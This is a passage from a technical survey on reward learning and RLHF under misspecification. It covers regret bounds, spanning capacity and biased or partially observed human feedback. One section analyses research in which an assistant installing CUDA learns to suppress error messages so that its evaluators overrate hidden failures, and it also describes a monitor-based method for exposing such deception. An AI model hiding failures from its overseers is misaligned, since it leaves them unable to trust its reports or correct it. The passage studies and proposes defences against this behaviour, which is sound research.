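Some misspecification is harmless if the learner uses the ratings differently. Lee and colleagues compare value regression with value difference regression, which fits the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. They illustrate the advantage of fitting differences with an example that has two contexts and two actions.

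Suppose the contexts are an easy prompt and a hard prompt, equally common, and the actions are a careful answer and a quick one. The careful answer's reward is 0.125 higher than the quick one's on both prompts, and each answer's reward is 0.75 higher on the easy prompt than on the hard one. The reference policy gives the quick answer 75% of the time on the easy prompt and 25% of the time on the hard one.

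| | Careful answer | Quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, easy prompt | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| True reward, hard prompt | 0.125 | 0 |
| Average rating in the data | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

Quick answers have the higher average rating because most of them are answers to the easy prompt. (Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.)

The class contains two candidates, neither of which depends on the prompt. The first assigns 0.125 to careful answers and 0 to quick ones, which matches the true difference between them. The second assigns the average ratings, 0.3125 to careful answers and 0.5625 to quick ones. The first has a mean squared error of 0.28, because it omits the 0.75 that every answer to the easy prompt receives, while the second has an error of 0.105. Value regression therefore selects the second candidate, which leads to quick answers on both prompts and a regret of 0.125.

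More data makes this mistake more likely. With 35 randomly drawn prompts, value regression already selects the wrong candidate with probability at least 95%.

Difference regression selects the right candidate because subtracting one rating from another cancels the extra 0.75. The true difference between a careful and a quick answer is 0.125 for both prompts. The first candidate predicts this exactly, and the second predicts −0.25. If the ratings have no noise, difference regression selects the first candidate whenever at least one sampled prompt has both a careful and a quick answer. With two answers to each of ten sampled prompts, the probability that no prompt has both is below 1%.

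The general condition is weak realizability, which requires a candidate f* in F and a function b that depends only on the prompt such that

r(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b(x).

For difference regression, the class needs to contain the right differences between responses, but not the right overall level for each prompt. The error bound for such a finite class has no ε term, and the regret approaches zero as the number of prompts grows if C is finite. Difference regression has a second advantage when ratings vary much more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt, because the sampling error from the scale of the ratings shrinks with the total number of ratings, N, instead of the number of prompts, N_x.

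Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model remove b(x) automatically, so the ambiguity that makes the maximin value hard to define helps here. But Lee and colleagues prove their results for squared errors on numerical ratings, and leave open whether they also hold for the logistic loss that developers use with preference data.

Weak realizability is still a strong assumption. If users care about accuracy much more in answers to medical questions than in answers to trivia, but every candidate gives accuracy the same weight everywhere, then the differences they predict are wrong, and subtracting ratings does not correct them. Subtracting ratings also doesn't help in the problem used to prove the lower bound, because every candidate predicts a difference of 0 where the true difference is 0.141 or −0.141.

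### When differencing costs more variance

Subtracting ratings also discards information. Suppose an answer is worth θ without a citation and 2θ with one, and the reference policy includes a citation 1% of the time. If this model is right, every rating helps to estimate θ, which is also the value a citation adds. Difference regression learns only from pairs in which exactly one answer has a citation, about 2% of all pairs. It needs about 100 times as many ratings to estimate θ equally well.

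Value regression's advantage depends on the assumption that an ordinary answer and a citation are worth the same amount. If a prompt-dependent baseline also affects the ratings, value regression may attribute part of the baseline's effect to θ. Difference regression would avoid that bias but need more data.

Lee and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a simulation with 15 features, 200 contexts and eight sampled actions per context. The actions fell into two groups, and which group was better depended on the context. For each context, the reference policy took 98% of its actions from one group. The researchers then added a baseline that depended only on the context, and varied its typical size relative to the part of the reward that depended on the action:

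| Typical size of the baseline | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of value regression minus regret of difference regression | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |

Value regression was better only without a baseline, and then only slightly. When the reference policy took all its actions from one group, however, difference regression had no comparisons between the groups, and without a baseline its regret was 0.839 higher.

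A developer usually doesn't know how large the baseline is. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a weighted mixture of the two losses, choosing the weight by testing predicted differences on held-out contexts. The mixture did about as well as the better method whenever the data included both groups, but it failed when one group was missing, because the held-out data lacked that group too.

Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on language-model responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models each provided a separate set of ratings. The researchers trained linear reward models on 800 prompts and tested them on the other 200. Difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three sets of ratings once there were at least 64 rated responses per prompt. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%,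 13.0% and 24.0%. Few developers collect 64 human ratings per prompt, so the result is more relevant to automated ratings. The experiment also doesn't show how well weak realizability describes human judgments.

### Whether anyone can compute the bounds

For a neural reward model, nobody knows ε, and the number of candidates is infinite. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing RLHF guarantees depend on such unknowns. They propose a bound that depends on the dataset and the learned parameters.

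Each comparison has a gradient vector, which records how sensitive the predicted reward difference is to each of the model's d parameters. The vector shows which parameters the comparison provides information about. Multiplying each vector by its own transpose and averaging the results gives a d × d matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue, α, measures how much information the data provide about the least constrained combination of parameters. If α = 0, some change to the parameters has no first-order effect on any predicted reward difference, and the bound no longer applies.

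If the reward is linear in its parameters and the fit uses no regularization, their results give

regret ≤ (2b²/(αζ)) × √(8d ln(2d/δ)/n),

where n is the number of comparisons, b is the maximum length of a feature vector and ζ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. A developer can calculate everything on the right-hand side, but the result may be of little use. Suppose d = 84, b = 1, δ = 0.05 and all reward differences lie between −1 and 1, so that ζ is about 0.197. The value of α cannot exceed 4/84. Even at that value, the bound requires about 25 billion comparisons to guarantee a regret below 0.1. With 8,192 features, it requires about 36 quadrillion.

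For neural networks, the bound also requires limits on the network's second derivatives and the size of its parameters, and a sample larger than an unspecified threshold. Because n comparisons can constrain at most n independent combinations of parameters, α is 0 whenever the model has more parameters than the dataset has comparisons. The bound therefore excludes a reward model with billions of trainable parameters and a million comparisons.

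The eigenvalue may be more useful for deciding which comparisons to collect. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with 84 parameters for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, on 100 comparisons labelled by the true reward. The model predicted 73.4% of 10,000 comparisons correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised its accuracy to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%. This result supports their method of collecting data for a small model but does not test the regret bound's accuracy.

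Their bound also assumes realizability. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a meaningful bound holds when the best parameters lie outside the class, so they answer only the part of the objection about finite data.

A developer can partly get around the problem by measuring the prediction error of the fitted reward directly. The inequality regret ≤ 2γ√C holds for any fitted reward, whatever class it came from. If two people independently rate each response in a fresh sample from the reference policy, the average of

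(f̂ − first rating) × (f̂ − second rating)

is an unbiased estimate of γ², because the noise in the two ratings cancels on average. This includes the error from misspecification, so the developer doesn't need to know ε or count the candidates.

The coverage coefficient is then the main obstacle. If each of the 200 tokens in a response has a probability of 0.5 under the reference policy, the response has a probability of 2^(−200), and a policy that always gives it has a coefficient of about 10^60. The KL penalty prevents such concentration. Wu and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal penalized policy never makes a response more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does, where τ is the penalty's weight. This also limits the coverage coefficient for randomized policies to the same value. With γ = 0.01 and τ = 0.2, the coefficient is at most 148, and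 the bound guarantees that the policy's penalized value is within 0.24 of the best possible. Halving τ to 0.1 raises the limit on the coefficient to about 22,000 and the bound to 2.97, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

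## Skipping the reward model: competing with the best policy in a class

A learner that fits no reward model cannot fit a wrong one. It can instead take a class Π of policies, such as every setting of a neural network's parameters, estimate how much reward each policy would earn, and pick the best. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, worked out how much data this takes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy π̂ must satisfy

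value of π̂ ≥ (highest value of any policy in Π) − ε,

where ε is once more a tolerance, not an approximation error. This is agnostic policy learning. As in agnostic classification, the guarantee does not assume that Π contains the best possible policy.

### One decision at a time

Suppose the learner takes one action per context and observes its numerical reward. It can then evaluate every policy in Π from a single dataset. For each record where a policy π would have taken the same action, the learner divides the reward by the probability that the reference policy took that action. It counts every other record as 0 and averages over all records. This method, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate of π's value because the division corrects for how rarely each action appears in the data.

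It avoids the mistake that value regression made with careful and quick answers. Careful answers to the easy prompt, which are rare in the data, get a weight of 4, and careful answers to the hard prompt get 4/3. The estimates then average to the true values, 0.5 for always answering carefully and 0.375 for always answering quickly.

If the reference policy chooses uniformly among A actions, the sample size is of order

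A ln(|Π|/δ)/ε².

With ten actions and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 40,000 samples for 1,000 policies and 67,000 for a million, ignoring constants. For other reference policies, the largest coverage coefficient in Π replaces A in the main term.

This formula has no term for a misspecified reward, but it does not contradict the regret floor that Lee and colleagues proved, because their floor is relative to the best policy of all and the formula is relative to the best policy in Π. In the example behind their floor, the rare response was better or worse independently on each of 4,300 prompts. A class that is certain to contain the best policy therefore needs 2^4,300 members, a number whose natural logarithm is about 2,980. With a coverage coefficient of 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 120 million ratings. A smaller class needs fewer ratings, but its best policy may be mediocre, in which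 case the policy class is misspecified instead of the reward.

### Why many steps are harder

Now suppose the learner makes H decisions in a row, each of which affects the next state, and the total reward is between 0 and 1. Importance sampling still gives unbiased estimates, but random actions match a given policy at every step only once in A^H episodes on average. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about once in a million episodes.

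The learner could run each policy separately instead, but then the cost grows with |Π| and not with its logarithm. Li cites a lower bound showing that, for some classes, every method needs at least on the order of

min(A^H, |Π|, number of states × A)/ε²

samples. The difficulty is easiest to see in a tree where each sequence of 20 yes-or-no decisions leads to its own endpoint and only one endpoint has a reward. An episode tests one endpoint out of about a million. With a single yes-or-no decision, by contrast, every sample provides information about all the policies that would have made the same choice.

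### Spanning capacity

Some policy classes are much easier than this. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces the spanning capacity to measure the difference. It is defined using deterministic environments, which have a fixed starting state and in which each action leads to one fixed next state. The spanning capacity, span(Π), is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach at a single step h in any such environment. A reward could be hidden at any one of those pairs, so span(Π) is the largest number of places a learner using Π might have to search at one step, checking only one per episode.

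In one example class, each policy takes action 1 in one special state and action 0 everywhere else. With 20 steps and a million possible states at each step, the class has 20 million policies. In a deterministic environment, a policy follows the all-zeros path unless its special state lies on that path, in which case it leaves the path there and plays 0 from then on. At step 1 the class can reach two state-action pairs, since the starting state allows either action. Each further step adds one more place to leave the path, so the class can reach at most h + 1 pairs at step h. The spanning capacity is therefore 21.

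The same reasoning suggests how to learn this class. Just 21 policies can reproduce any trajectory of any policy in the class: one always plays 0, and the other 20 each play 1 throughout a single step. A learner that picks one of these 21 at random for each episode gets useful data about each of the 20 million policies in at least one episode out of 21, on average.

Simple rules can also have a very large spanning capacity. Suppose each state shows a number, and a policy plays 1 if the number is at or above its threshold. This class has VC dimension 1, so it is about as easy to learn as possible when there is one decision. But over many steps, an environment can run a binary search on the threshold. It shows the middle number first, then the middle of whichever half the policy's answer points to, and so on. After 20 steps, policies with 2^20 different thresholds reach 2^20 different state-action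 pairs. Linear policies with two features have the same problem.

### Which forms of access are enough

Whether a small spanning capacity is enough depends on how the learner can collect data. Li compares several forms of access, including hybrid resets, which *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced.

| Access | What the learner can do | Data needed to match the best policy in Π |
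|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Try any action in any state | Proportional to span(Π), up to a factor of H times the logarithm of the number of policies |
| Local simulator | Run episodes and restart from any state already visited | The same |
| Online | Only run episodes from the start | For some classes, more than any polynomial in span(Π) |
| μ-resets | Run episodes from the start or from a fixed, spread-out distribution of states | For some classes, more than any polynomial in the coverage of that distribution |
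| Hybrid resets | Combine a local simulator with μ-resets | Polynomial in the coverage, if a few hidden states generate all the observations |

With either of the first two forms, the learner can build trees. For each tree, it draws a starting state, then samples one outcome for every state and action that some policy in Π could reach. Each tree takes at most H × span(Π) samples and shows what every policy would have earned. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply as they do for a finite class of classifiers. For the 20 million policies above, with ε = δ = 0.05, about 16,400 trees are enough, or at most 6.9 million samples. Running each policy separately 16,400 times would take over 300 billion episodes.

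A learner with only online access cannot build such trees when the environment is random and has so many states that the learner practically never sees one twice. Li shows that, for any whole number ℓ from 2 to H, the required number of episodes can then grow like 1/ε^ℓ for classes whose spanning capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2), as long as 1/ε^ℓ does not exceed about 2^(H/3). A polynomial number of episodes is again enough if Π also has the sunflower property, which requires a small set of core policies that reproduce every policy's behavior except after a few special states. The class with one special state per policy has this property. Li leaves open whether some version of it is necessary.

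If the environment is deterministic, the learner can return to a state by replaying the actions that led there, so online access is enough. Text generation has this property once the prompt is fixed, because each new token extends the text. But a language model's policy class is so rich that its spanning capacity is probably extremely large.

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment, but Li proves that an easier environment does not always require fewer samples. Li's example has only two hidden states per step, good and bad. At each step, one unknown action keeps the state good and the other makes it bad for the rest of the episode. Only a full sequence of correct actions earns a reward. Observations almost never repeat, so the learner can't use them to identify the hidden state. It therefore needs a number of samples exponential in H, even with a generative model and even though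 Π contains the optimal policy.

Value functions, which predict the total future reward of each action, can help here. Suppose the learner has a class of value functions that contains the true one, and the environment is similarly easy to cover. An algorithm that Li cites then needs a number of samples polynomial in H and in the logarithm of the size of the class. A correct model can therefore guide exploration in a way that a policy class cannot, which is a disadvantage of doing without one.

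### When expert advice helps

An expert might guide the exploration instead. In Li's setup, the learner can ask the expert about any action in any state. The expert reports the expected total reward if the learner takes that action and the expert makes all later decisions.

If Π contains the expert's policy, the existing algorithm AggreVaTe needs on the order of H² ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes and A times as many questions, regardless of the spanning capacity. It runs its current mixture of policies, stops at a random step and asks the expert to score every action there. It then gives more weight to policies that would choose the high-scoring actions.

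This advantage can disappear when the expert's policy lies outside Π. Li's Theorem 6.2, stated informally with a proof sketch, concerns classes in which span(Π) = |Π|. To get within 1/4 of the best value, any learner needs at least on the order of |Π| samples from a generative model, or that many questions to the expert.

The proof hides a string of bits. With H = 21, the string has 20 bits and the environment works as follows:

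- The first 19 decisions, each 0 or 1, follow a known tree to one of 524,288 states.
- One of those states is the winning state. There, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and nothing that happens afterwards earns anything. The secret string consists of the path to the winning state followed by the correct action there.
- From any other state, the 20th decision earns nothing and leads at random to one of about 2.1 million final states. Each final state has one correct action, which earns 1, and the learner does not know which action it is.

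Each policy in Π plays a fixed string of 20 bits and then 0. The policy that plays the secret string earns 1. A policy that misses the winning state earns about 0.5 on average, because 0 is the correct final action in about half of the final states.

The expert knows the correct action in every final state, so it can earn 1 from any state in the tree. When the learner asks about any of the first 19 decisions, the expert therefore scores both actions 1. These scores are accurate, but they don't help a learner whose policies can't choose the last action as the expert would. The only informative score before the last step is the 0 for the wrong action in the winning state. To find that state, the learner has to check about half of the 524,288 candidates on average.

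The learner could ignore Π and learn the final actions instead. If it knows the correct action in a fraction q of the final states and guesses in the rest, it earns (1 + q)/2. Earning 0.75 therefore requires knowing about half of the correct actions, which takes roughly a million questions. Watching the expert does not help either, because an expert who breaks ties by always choosing 0 follows the same path through the tree whatever the secret string is, unless that path leads to the winning state.

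The best policy in Π earns exactly as much as the expert here. This rules out any query-efficient guarantee that the learner will lose at most ε more than the best policy in Π loses relative to the expert.

Other measures of misspecification do allow guarantees. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), for example, uses the probability that a policy departs from the expert at least once in an episode. The policy in Π closest to the expert who always breaks ties with 0 plays 0 throughout, and it departs from that expert in about half of all episodes. A guarantee based on this probability can hold in this example, but it permits a large loss.

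Adding the expert's policy to Π would help if the developer knew that policy. To be sure of including it otherwise, the developer would need a policy for every possible list of correct final actions. The logarithm of the size of that class is about 1.45 million, so AggreVaTe would again need millions of questions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a related example in which any class containing every possible expert is exponentially large, although a two-dimensional class contains all the experts' value functions.

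*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes Li's result as a limit on computation, but the theorem concerns the number of queries, so a faster computer would not get around it. The paper also gives a statistically optimal imitation algorithm for the misspecified case, though even an optimal algorithm can have a weak guarantee when no policy in the class resembles the expert.

### Human annotators as experts

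Li's practical example is a neural network that learns from human annotators. We have no reason to expect any setting of the network's parameters to reproduce an annotator's judgment exactly, so the annotator's policy probably lies outside Π.

Experts may misjudge a learner's step because they judge it by what they themselves could do next. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a skier learning from an expert who takes the fast route. One learner policy takes an easy route and loses a little time. The other copies the expert's first move, can't manage the rest of the fast route and fails catastrophically. Scoring the first move as if the expert would ski the rest favors the second policy.

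Similarly, an annotator might approve the first half of a proof because they can see how to finish it, even if the model can't. Asking how well the model itself would finish avoids the skier's mistake, though someone then has to run the model from that point and judge the results. In Li's example, the learner would still have to search for the winning state. But the theorem describes a worst case, and most advice is probably more informative than identical scores for every early action.

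### The learner still has to observe the reward

All these results assume that the learner sees numerical rewards generated by the true reward function. Comparisons between responses do not provide such rewards. If a fitted reward model supplies them instead, the learner finds a policy that is nearly the best in Π under that model, so the model's errors again affect the choice of policy.

Direct ratings can be incomplete too. If Π consists of the three chatbots whose harmlessness is unmeasured, a learner that treats accuracy as the reward will pick A, and its regret under the true reward can still be as high as 0.30.

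## When the assumed model of human feedback is wrong

A developer can have the right class of rewards and still learn the wrong reward by misinterpreting people's feedback. Methods that fit a reward to comparisons usually assume that people know what happened, judge it by the true reward, and make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but any of these assumptions can be false.

### Biased feedback on a subset of prompts

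Suppose 5% of a chatbot's prompts are medical, and on these prompts annotators prefer confident answers to cautious ones 60% of the time. Confident answers may be better there, or the annotators may be biased toward confidence when cautious answers are better.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses this kind of problem with two possible worlds, whose reward functions differ only on a fraction α of contexts, called the hard ones. The separation γ is the average loss, over all contexts, from using one world's best policy in the other. If the wrong style of answer costs 1 on every medical prompt, γ is 0.05. On hard contexts, the labels favor one answer with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, depending on the world, so a 60% preference corresponds to ε = 0.1. On all other contexts the labels are coin flips. Gaikwad's theorem states that for any learner with n queries, the expected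 regret in at least one of the worlds is at least

(γ/4) exp(−nακ(ε)), where κ(ε) = 4ε artanh(2ε).

Here κ(ε), which is about 8ε² when ε is small, measures how much information one label from a hard context gives about which world is real. A query concerns a hard context with probability at most α, so n queries provide at most nακ(ε) of this information. Any test for telling the worlds apart therefore has an average error probability of at least ¼ exp(−nακ(ε)), and each error causes a loss of γ.

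In the medical example, this lower bound is 0.008 after 100 queries and 0.0002 after 1,000. That is surprisingly fast for a barrier due to misleading feedback, and it happens because Gaikwad's proof does not match the set-up. In the set-up, labels favor the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But with only two answers, the better one also switches between the worlds, so annotators choose the confident answer 60% of the time in both. The data are then identical, and every learner has a regret of at least γ/2 = 0.025 in one of the worlds, however many queries it makes. The proof instead assumes that annotators choose the confident answer 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other. Such labels are weak evidence but not misleading, so the exponential bound describes a shortage of information and understates the harm from truly biased feedback.

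Gaikwad's remedy is a calibration oracle, a function that flags the hard contexts. The learner draws prompts until the oracle flags one, asks for a comparison there, and follows the majority over T flagged prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²), so

T = ln(γ/η)/(2ε²)

comparisons are enough for an expected regret of η, and finding them takes T/α prompts on average. For η = 0.005 in the medical example, that is 116 comparisons and about 2,300 prompts. A learner that simply pooled the labels from all prompts would need about 46,000 comparisons, because the coin flips would drown out the medical labels.

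The oracle saves a lot of labelling, but the lower bound still holds because it covers even learners that know which contexts are hard. The oracle also can't help in the version where both worlds produce the same labels, since knowing that the medical prompts are the problem doesn't show whether the annotators are right about them. To find that out, the developer needs a more trustworthy source of labels. If specialists recognize the better style 90% of the time, eight of their comparisons on medical prompts are enough for the same guarantee.

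Building such an oracle would be difficult. Gaikwad suggests flagging contexts where a preference model predicts the labels badly, or where two models trained on different views of the data disagree. But a consistent bias is easy to predict. If annotators reliably favor confidence in medical answers, one model will predict their labels well and two models will agree, so neither method will flag the bias. Comparing annotators' labels with specialists' labels on a random sample is more promising, although a sample of 400 prompts would contain only about 20 medical ones.

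False alarms also increase the number of comparisons needed. If a detector flags 80% of the medical prompts and 10% of the others, about 70% of the flagged prompts are false alarms, and the majority vote needs about 1,300 comparisons instead of 116. Gaikwad's formula for imperfect oracles accounts for the missed prompts but not for the false alarms. Gaikwad also describes simulations for testing the bounds, but reports no results from them.

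### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can also give misleading feedback because they lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only an observation of what the system did, such as a log file. The evaluator assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the observation, then judges the observation by the average return under those probabilities. The evaluator's choices follow Bradley–Terry, but with these averages in place of the true returns.

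In their main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. If it tries, it can either let the log show any error or suppress error messages. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and we can suppose that hiding the failure subtracts another 1. If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure, and the evaluator considers these equally likely.

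| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Failure admitted | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| Failure hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| Stopped after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

The hidden failure is worse than the admitted one, but the evaluator rates it higher and, under Bradley–Terry, prefers it 88% of the time. If half of all attempts succeed, a normal attempt is worth 3.5 on average and appears so to the evaluator, while an attempt with suppressed errors is worth 3 on average but appears to be worth 4.5. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF therefore trains the assistant to suppress errors. To reverse this, the evaluator would have to assign a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure when the log shows only the drivers.

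A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different mistake. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that the resulting log hides a failure will value stopping at −4.4, which is below the −2.5 average for a normal attempt. The assistant then learns to make the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because a visible error shows that it is not hiding one.

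Lang and colleagues call the first mistake deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, if events fully determine the observations, at least one occurs whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

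An evaluator who knew exactly which policy the assistant was following would make neither mistake. If they knew that the assistant always attempts the installation with errors suppressed, they would recognize that a log showing only the drivers means the installation failed. But training changes the policy, and evaluators can't be expected to keep up with every change.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

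If the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, it can interpret the estimate of −2 as an average over stopping and hiding a failure, instead of treating it as the return of both. Lang and colleagues show that some ambiguity can remain even then. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can determine the returns only up to a constant and up to any change that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. (The change must also be one that some reward function can produce.)

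In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback determines only their average return, which is 11. Returns of 21 with suppression and 1 without it would lead the evaluator to make the same choices. A learner that adopted these returns would value suppression at 8 and a normal attempt at −1.5, so it would still teach the assistant to hide errors. In other problems, this kind of ambiguity can make regret arbitrarily large.

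Lang and colleagues tested four settings with a simulated evaluator, two based on the CUDA example and two on a similar example about installing Python packages. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose the best action in three. The feedback was still ambiguous in one of those three, and they attribute that success to luck. They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred returns.

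Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether an installation failed. Each sequence of events has a list of true feature strengths, and each observation has a list of the strengths the evaluator believes are present. The true return is a weighted sum of the true strengths, and the evaluator's score is a sum of the believed strengths with the same unknown weights. The scores determine the true return if every true list is a linear combination of the believed lists.

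Suppose the evaluator of the CUDA installation cares about exactly four features: installed drivers, installed CUDA, a failed attempt and a hidden failure. Suppose also that the evaluator gives numerical scores, as Lang and Forré assume in their main results. A completely empty log, which could mean that the assistant did nothing or hid a failed attempt to install CUDA without the drivers, gets a score of −3. The learner can then work out all four weights:

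1. A log showing only the drivers scores −2, which is 1 more than the empty log, so the drivers are worth 1.
2. Drivers followed by an error score −4, so a failure is worth −5.
3. The empty log's score of −3 is half the value of a hidden failure, whose total is therefore −6. Hiding it accounts for −1.
4. Drivers and CUDA together score 11, so CUDA is worth 10.

The ambiguity is gone because the four features do not allow a separate value for "success with suppressed errors". It returns if the evaluator might care about that too. Comparisons alone would not be enough here either, since they reveal only the differences between the scores.

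A developer may not know the evaluator's exact features or beliefs. Lang and Forré show that the developer can then use a different model, if it can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained model's internal representations, but do not test the idea.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that hand-specified beliefs do not transfer to the open-ended tasks that AI agents perform. They train a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's whole trajectory and point out deception. A fixed verifier checks each claim. The monitor receives a reward of c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and −c otherwise, and the agent loses λ times the monitor's reward.

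In the CUDA example, suppressing errors appears to earn 1 more than a normal attempt and hides a failure half the time, so a penalty λc of more than 2 per hidden failure would make it unprofitable. The general condition in Li and colleagues' theorem is stricter and requires more than 3. They prove that if the verifier is perfect, the penalty is large enough and some truly optimal policy is free of deception, then the agent does not deceive in any equilibrium of this game. An imperfect verifier also works if its average error on every input is below c/2 and the remaining penalty is large enough. But working out a sufficient penalty requires knowing how much a deceptive policy gains from the evaluator's mistakes, which depends on the unknown true return.

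In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in an online shopping task, and the gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The method relies on a monitor with access to all the relevant information instead of inferring what a partly informed evaluator wants. It would not help if the important consequences never appeared in the recorded trajectory.

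### When people do not follow Bradley–Terry

Even fully informed people may not choose as Bradley–Terry predicts. The model assumes that the link function, the curve that converts a difference in reward into a choice probability, is logistic.

Suppose a safe action always leads to a good outcome worth 0.9, while a risky action has a 60% chance of an excellent outcome worth 1 and a 40% chance of a terrible outcome worth 0. The safe action is better by 0.3. Now suppose that people choose the better of any two outcomes about 75% of the time, almost regardless of how much better it is. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the outcomes correctly but, on a scale from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent), puts the good one at about 0.5. The safe action then appears to be worth about 0.5 and the risky one 0.6, so the learner takes the risky action and has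 a regret of 0.3, even with unlimited comparisons.

Some patterns of choice do not fit any reward. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. If the dataset has no comparisons of A with C, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first and predicts that people would choose it over C 69% of the time. If the dataset instead lacks comparisons of A with B, the fit ranks B first. Regret has no clear meaning here because no true reward exists to measure it against.

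Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, cite such cycles as one reason to expect Bradley–Terry to be misspecified. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), keeps the simple reward-based model but fits it with help from a more flexible auxiliary model of people's choices. The loss has three parts:

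loss on the real labels
− expected loss on the same pairs, with labels from the auxiliary model
+ expected loss on new pairs from the reference policy, with labels from the auxiliary model.

If the developer knows the reference policy that generated the responses, the second and third parts cancel on average, so the correction does not change what the fit converges to. It still reduces noise because the first two parts tend to be high or low on the same pairs.

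Let θ̄ be the parameters that the misspecified model would reach with unlimited data. Under regularity conditions, Ye and colleagues show that the expected regret is

regret at θ̄ + a term proportional to the variance of the estimate + a smaller remainder.

VRPO reduces the second term if the auxiliary model approaches people's true choice probabilities as the data grow. It leaves the first term, which comes from misspecification, the same as under the standard method. In the example with the risky action, VRPO would still put the good outcome halfway up the scale, and would need less data to settle on the risky action. It is therefore robust only in the sense that it makes better use of a limited dataset when the assumed model of feedback is wrong; it does not correct that model. If the assumed model is right, VRPO in theory brings no improvement in large samples.

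Some of the experimental gains were still large. Ye and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of human preferences. GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, preferred VRPO's responses to those of direct preference optimization (DPO) about 80% of the time. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Gains on a summarization task were modest, which the researchers attribute to an inaccurate reference policy. In a simulation where Bradley–Terry was correct and the highest possible reward was 1, VRPO earned about 0.95 when its reference policy and auxiliary model were both correct, and less than 0.8 when neither was. The win rates measure another language model's preferences, so they don't show how much of the regret from misspecification remains.

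### Learning without a known link function

A learner can avoid assuming a link function if it uses only which of two policies people prefer, and not how often they prefer it. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, developed an algorithm that does this, which appeared at the NeurIPS 2025 conference under the title *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*. Each update has four steps:

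1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Generate N pairs of batches, each pair containing D trajectories from the old policy and D from the changed one.
3. Ask people which batch in each pair has the higher average return.
4. Move the parameters in the random direction if the majority prefers the changed policy, and in the opposite direction otherwise.

The link function can be any smooth, strictly increasing curve that gives 50% for equal returns, treats the two options symmetrically and has a positive slope at zero. The policy's value must also vary smoothly with its parameters.

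The batches matter because people comparing single trajectories can prefer the worse action more often than not. In the earlier example, the risky action has the better outcome in 60% of cases, so people who compare one result of each action prefer the risky one 55% of the time. A majority vote over many such comparisons would favor the risky action, even though it is worse. If people instead compare batches of ten and judge the averages accurately, they prefer the safe action about 74% of the time. Accurate judgment is a demanding assumption, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that humans may not aggregate large batches accurately.

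After T updates, the average length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the value still changes with the parameters, is at most of order

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√s · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

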